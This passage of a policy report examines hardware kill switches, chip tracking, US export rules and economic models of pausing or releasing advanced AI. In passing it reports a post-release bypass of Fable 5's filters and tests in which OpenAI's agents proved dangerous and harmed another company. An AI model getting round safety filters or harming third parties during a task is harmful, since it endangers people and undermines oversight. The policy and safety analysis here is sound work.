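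CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure hardware. Ansari cites another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If firms began in January 2027, widespread coverage would arrive between mid-2032 and early 2035. Older chips would keep working in the meantime, and anyone holding smuggled ones would have little reason to install a firmware update. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

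### The US chip-security bills

In 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned a bill that would have come close to offline licensing. It would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and keeping unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven colleagues introduced that May, focused on tracking, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

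One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a signed request from a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai would take at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away.

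The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 doesn't require this method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that also accepts other technical or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require measures that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but these would not have to include a shutdown switch. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable audit and wants inspections at random times.

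The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reports that NVIDIA has also built optional software that gives operators a rough location for its newer Blackwell chips. This evidence makes a strong case that basic tracking is feasible, though determined smugglers would be harder to track than cooperative operators.

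By 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

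### Restricting remote use without changing the chip

A Chinese company can rent advanced chips in another country instead of smuggling them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to restrict this. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

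Here "licence" means a government permit, not a digital file. The chips perform no checks and will run for anyone with access. Enforcement depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers, and on the threat of penalties. BIS (2026) describes the purpose as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

This approach has practical advantages over a hardware switch. It applies to chips already in use, an operator can cut off one customer while still serving the rest, and a permit can restore access without changing the machines. It is also easier to apply than the June order against Fable 5, because it depends on where a company is based, not on each user's nationality. But it doesn't distinguish dangerous work from ordinary work. A Chinese firm designing medicines needs the same permit as one training a model for cyberattacks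 if both use enough computing power.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US if they meet reporting requirements. A local cloud company may therefore face delays that an American competitor in the same country avoids.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

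In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted export restrictions on NVIDIA's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal security (PC Gamer, *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*). The regulator demanded documentation (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*), and NVIDIA denied that its chips had any back doors. The White House official Michael Kratsios then confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better (Taipei Times (2025)). His statement gave foreign buyers a reason to wonder about later chips, though it is not evidence of a back door in the H20.

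NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states could exploit. NVIDIA's processors also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a fault or an attack could do damage outside AI laboratories. The company compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

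NVIDIA cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip gave officials a way to read users' encrypted communications, and researchers found serious flaws in it. NVIDIA warns that mandatory switches would likewise destroy trust in American technology. It prefers optional software that customers control, such as tools for monitoring and repair.

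CNAS's proposal avoids part of this criticism. Its licences would be openly declared, with no secret monitoring or back doors, and would apply mainly to data-centre chips, so most medical scanners would be unaffected. Supporters of flexHEGs want open-source designs for the supervising processor so that outsiders can inspect it. Petrie also proposes that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips, because a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

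Even with openness, the licensing keys remain a single point of failure, because whoever holds them can stop the chips. Petrie accepts that an attacker could permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy of the keys, or issue unlimited licences by stealing them. The proposed precautions include keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

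The loss of trust is harder to prevent. Open-weight models protect foreign companies against a US cutoff, and licensed chips would remove that protection unless the buyers trusted the licensing authority.

Supporters reply that secure chips could open markets. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests enforcing limits on exported chips through location checks, fixed sets and offline licences. CNAS proposes offering manufacturers better access to export markets in return for adding security features. Buyers who would otherwise get no chip might well accept a licensed one, but those who can already get unrestricted chips have little reason to.

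### Who should hold the keys

Sharing control among governments could make licensed chips more acceptable abroad, but the result depends on how many must agree. If *n* authorities hold keys and each renewal needs *k* signatures, a forger needs *k* keys, while *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block renewal. With nine authorities, the choices look like this:

| Signatures needed to renew | Keys a forger must steal | Refusals that stop the chips |
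|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Petrie mentions two-thirds, or six of nine, as a possible requirement. Flexible guarantees could require approval from a majority of a chosen group of governments, or from all of them. Ansari presents this as a way to reduce any single country's control. But if renewal required every government's signature, any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, which is the power foreign buyers fear.

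Requiring only one signature would protect owners from a hostile government, but a single permissive authority could then keep chips running after the other eight had agreed to stop them. Ansari found that nobody has yet designed a detailed system for sharing this power.

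## Economic models of restriction and innovation

Whoever controls a chip's licence, or any other cutoff, has to weigh the harm a restriction prevents against the benefits people lose. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this choice. Most of the numbers in them are guesses, but the models help identify which assumptions favour a pause and which favour a faster release.

### A halt, a tiered release or no restriction

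A restriction is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it blocks. This rule extends the earlier comparison of false stops and missed stops to restrictions that prevent only part of the harm and block only part of the benefit.

Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 100 a year, but would also do harm worth 2,000 a year if it turned out to be dangerous. A full halt prevents all of the harm and loses all of the benefit. A tiered release prevents 90 per cent of the harm and keeps 80 per cent of the benefit. The expected net value of one year is then:

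| Chance that the model is dangerous | No restriction | Tiered release | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90 | 79 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 50% | −900 | −20 | 0 |

The tiered release is the best choice when the chance of danger is between about 1.1 and 40 per cent. If it prevents only half the harm because of jailbreaks, that range shrinks to between 2 and 8 per cent.

The answer can change if people learn from the first year and can reverse their choice. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous and will be useful for two years, and a year of tiered release is certain to reveal any danger. If the model proves safe, everyone gets it in the second year.

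| First year | Second year | Expected value over both years |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, without tests | Halt | 0 |
| Tiered release | The developer withdraws the model if it is dangerous | 30 |
| Tiered release | Nobody can withdraw the model | −30 |
| Halt, with tests that catch every dangerous model | Full release if it passes | 50 |
| Halt, with tests that catch 60% of dangerous models | Tiered release if it passes | 16 |

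The trial loses 20 on average in its first year, but it creates an even chance of gaining 100 in the second. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a later choice open. If no tests are available, a reliable way to withdraw the model is worth 30 in this example, because the best choice without it is to halt. Waiting also has option value if laboratory tests are good enough. They would have to catch about 83 per cent of dangerous models to do as well as the trial.

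### Gradual adoption while the damage is uncertain

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this problem for a whole economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may eventually cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors can switch back, while others cannot and suffer lasting damage. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

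In this model, people grow more confident only as years pass without a disaster, regardless of how many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and, if so, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

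*N* − *O* > *pλs* [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*N* / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, *p* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and *s* is the chance that the sector would be stuck. *D* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's new output, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. The bracket adds up the old output that a stuck sector gives up and the damage in excess of what it still produces.

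The least harmful sectors should therefore switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half of the sectors that have switched would be unable to switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

Faster growth delays adoption because it makes future damage larger. The model divides the damage by the gap between the discount rate, 4 per cent, and the growth rate. That gap is 1.4 percentage points in the slower case and 0.2 in the faster one, so the same damage has seven times the weight. The delay therefore depends on a discount rate only slightly above the growth rate. Sectors where the damage is smaller than the output should adopt sooner when growth is faster.

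In this model, being able to stop a technology is a reason to adopt it sooner, because a cutoff that worked would reduce *s*, the chance of being stuck. If it lowered *s* from 50 to 10 per cent, the same equation would give full adoption after about 22 years in the slower case and 34 in the faster one.

Unregulated companies adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Regulators could correct this with a separate tax for each sector, but they would need to know a lot about the damage. A single tax can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, which is a problem if the most harmful uses cost their operators little. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that regulators can improve on an unregulated market by barring the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date. Such a rule resembles restricting one ability or user group while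 leaving the rest of a service running.

### When people learn only from use

Some harms may not appear until people use a technology widely. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, but they can't as easily test whether it leaves a generation of students less motivated. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, therefore assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI.

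His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and, with probability *p*, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. People value the second period at a fraction *β* of the first. If they can abandon a harmful technology after the first period, full adoption is worth *b* − *pd* + *β*(1 − *p*)*b*, which is positive when

*p* < (1 + *β*)*b* / (*d* + *βb*).

(The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff implies a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and *β* of 0.9, adoption is worthwhile up to a 49 per cent chance of harm. Without learning, the limit would be 33 per cent. The best level of first-period adoption in this example depends on whether people can reverse it:

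| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Full | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | Full | About 59% |
| 40% | None | Full | None |

At 40 per cent, adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but gains 0.54 in the second if people can withdraw. Without that option, adoption is not worthwhile.

The events of 2026 support parts of both models. Despite extensive outside testing before launch, the bypass of Fable 5's filters was discovered only after release, which fits Gans's assumption. Tests showed that OpenAI's agents were dangerous before any release, so learning did not require public use, but the tests harmed another company.

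In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His argument is close to the case for tiered release. In his own model, however, adoption in 5 per cent of uses has only a 5 per cent chance of revealing a harm. People would therefore learn enough from small experiments only if they monitored them much more closely than ordinary use.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

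*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology it can never scale back. Learning comes both from using the technology and from the passage of time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too eager to scale up because it gets an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the decision were its own, and lets the company choose any level up to that point. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the company might learn and all the degrees of eagerness they consider. When an overeager company chooses to stay below the cap, the regulator doesn't need to correct it, because society has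 at least as much reason to wait.

With a finite number of technology levels, this policy is also provably the only one that has that guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge lacked this second property, since the company had a reason to drop it once it expected rivals to continue. But the model has only one company, and its regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced, neither of which is true of frontier AI at present.

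The regulator must also keep revising the cap. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes "ossification", in which procedures become so burdensome that agencies stop updating their rules. A restriction can then be as hard to reverse as the technology it covers, so regulators should count the option value of not being locked into either.

### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

Nobody can reverse extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a chance *x* of ending humanity. People should continue until

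*v*(*c*) = *g* / *x*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of yearly consumption. It rises as people become richer, because they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose by dying.

With growth of 10 per cent, the result depends strongly on how quickly additional consumption loses value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

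| Risk aversion | Extinction risk of 1% a year | Extinction risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use AI for 40 years: consumption rises 55-fold, total risk 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | Use AI for 4.5 years: consumption rises 57%, total risk 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | Use AI for 2.4 years: consumption rises 27%, total risk 2% | Stop at once |

If risk aversion is 2, well-being can rise at most a sixth above the present American average, so even infinite wealth would not justify an extinction risk above one in seven.

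Jones made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, so the table is not a guide to how long to run a real system. It shows how valuable a safeguard could be. In the top row, halving the yearly risk from 2 to 1 per cent changes the best policy from stopping immediately to running the system for 40 years.

Jones finds an exception when AI also prevents deaths. Longer life doesn't lose its value as quickly as additional consumption, so people might accept a much larger risk to obtain it. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. Under the corrected code from August 2025, some pause is optimal in certain cases.

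### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his analysis on that exception. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching immediately had a chance *x* of killing everyone, it would still raise average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* was below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, *x* would have to be below 33 per cent.

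The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of making the system safer first. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays:

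| Risk today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

When safety work is slow, waiting achieves little, and people continue to die of other causes in the meantime. A short wait is enough when the work is fast, so delays are longest when the risk is high and progress is moderate. One such delay, of 9.4 years, still ends with a 19 per cent chance that AI kills everyone.

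Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. When safety tests are available, the best launch date depends on their results, so developers should launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This argument supports having a strong cutoff ready at deployment.

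His conclusions depend partly on medical progress. He writes that if people could expect treatments for ageing without superintelligence, they might reasonably wait 50 years for a safer launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance.

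### Rivals, patients, defenders and investors

None of these models includes rival developers who continue after one stops. Such rivals can reduce both the harm a halt prevents and the benefits it loses. In the opening example, if the chance of danger is 10 per cent, a full halt prevents expected harm of 200 and loses benefits of 100. If rivals replace 60 per cent of each, the halt prevents harm of 80 and loses benefits of 40, so it is still worthwhile. The argument against stopping alone is strongest when rivals replace more of the harm than of the benefit. This could happen if attackers switch to an open-weight model with no filters while hospitals wait for an approved supplier, though open models usually take some months to catch up.

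*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that companies may be unable to give up even small gains from AI once competitors have them, as long as those gains cover the cost of adoption. Voluntary restraint can therefore fail even when AI's overall benefits are modest.

The economic models also treat restriction as reducing harm, but withdrawing an AI model from defenders can increase it. Delay also harms patients. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent 1 per cent of these deaths, delaying the resulting treatments by a year would lead to about 620,000 preventable deaths. Halting one AI model for a year would lead to fewer, unless it delayed those treatments by the full year.

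The risk of unpredictable shutdowns can deter companies from starting useful projects. Suppose that adapting a business to an AI service costs 100 and earns 120 if the service stays available. If a shutdown would wipe out the earnings, the project is worthwhile only when the chance of a shutdown is below about 17 per cent. With a fallback that preserves 80 per cent of the earnings, the project is worthwhile up to a chance of about 83 per cent. Measured losses from short interruptions don't include projects that were never started, because they concern people who had already adopted the service. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

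A cutoff can also encourage investment, as supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue. Suppose the same project has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that costs 500. Its expected return falls to 70, and the company rejects it. If the company can stop the system in time to limit the damage to 100, the expected return is 110, and the project goes ahead.

### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI might find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. If they are right, a brief pause may delay few cures, and reforming how regulators test drugs could save more lives than releasing the next model a few months earlier.

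They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a broad set of defences, of which they call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by repairing software quickly or keeping hospitals running when a system fails.

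In the decision rule, resilience reduces the harm a dangerous system can do. If it halved the harm in the opening example to 1,000, an unrestricted release would be better than a full halt when the chance of danger was below 10 per cent, rather than below 5. Unlike a filter, resilience also works against downloaded models. But it is slow to build, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing shows, so society may still need a temporary restriction while the defences improve.

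Public institutions also need to prepare. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock warn that governments that wait for unmistakable risks before building the capacity to act will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Preparing a cutoff costs much less than using it and leaves open the choice of whether to use it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, including whether tests reveal dangers before release, whether a withdrawal reaches every copy, how quickly safety research reduces risk, whether rivals replace a restricted model and how fast AI is adopted. On adoption, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts people who expect AI to overcome its own deployment problems with those who expect regulation, liability and infrastructure to delay deployment regardless of AI's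 abilities. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, though businesses were still slow to use them in production.

The size of a catastrophe is a factual question that nobody can answer from experience. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the US government have severe AI risks priced the way it already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The estimates would be rough, but others could inspect and challenge the assumptions.

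How long to delay advanced AI depends partly on how much weight to give people who don't yet exist, which evidence can't settle. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against other threats to humanity's survival while we wait. If the initial AI risk is 50 per cent, safety work cuts it by 10 per cent a year, and other threats carry a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should wait about 38 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. Bostrom's formula, which counts only the lifespans of people alive now, gives 9.4 years on the same assumptions about AI risk.

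People alive now also have different interests. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safe one, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date. A healthy 20-year-old has more time to wait, and could reasonably want different restrictions even while agreeing with the first group on every probability.
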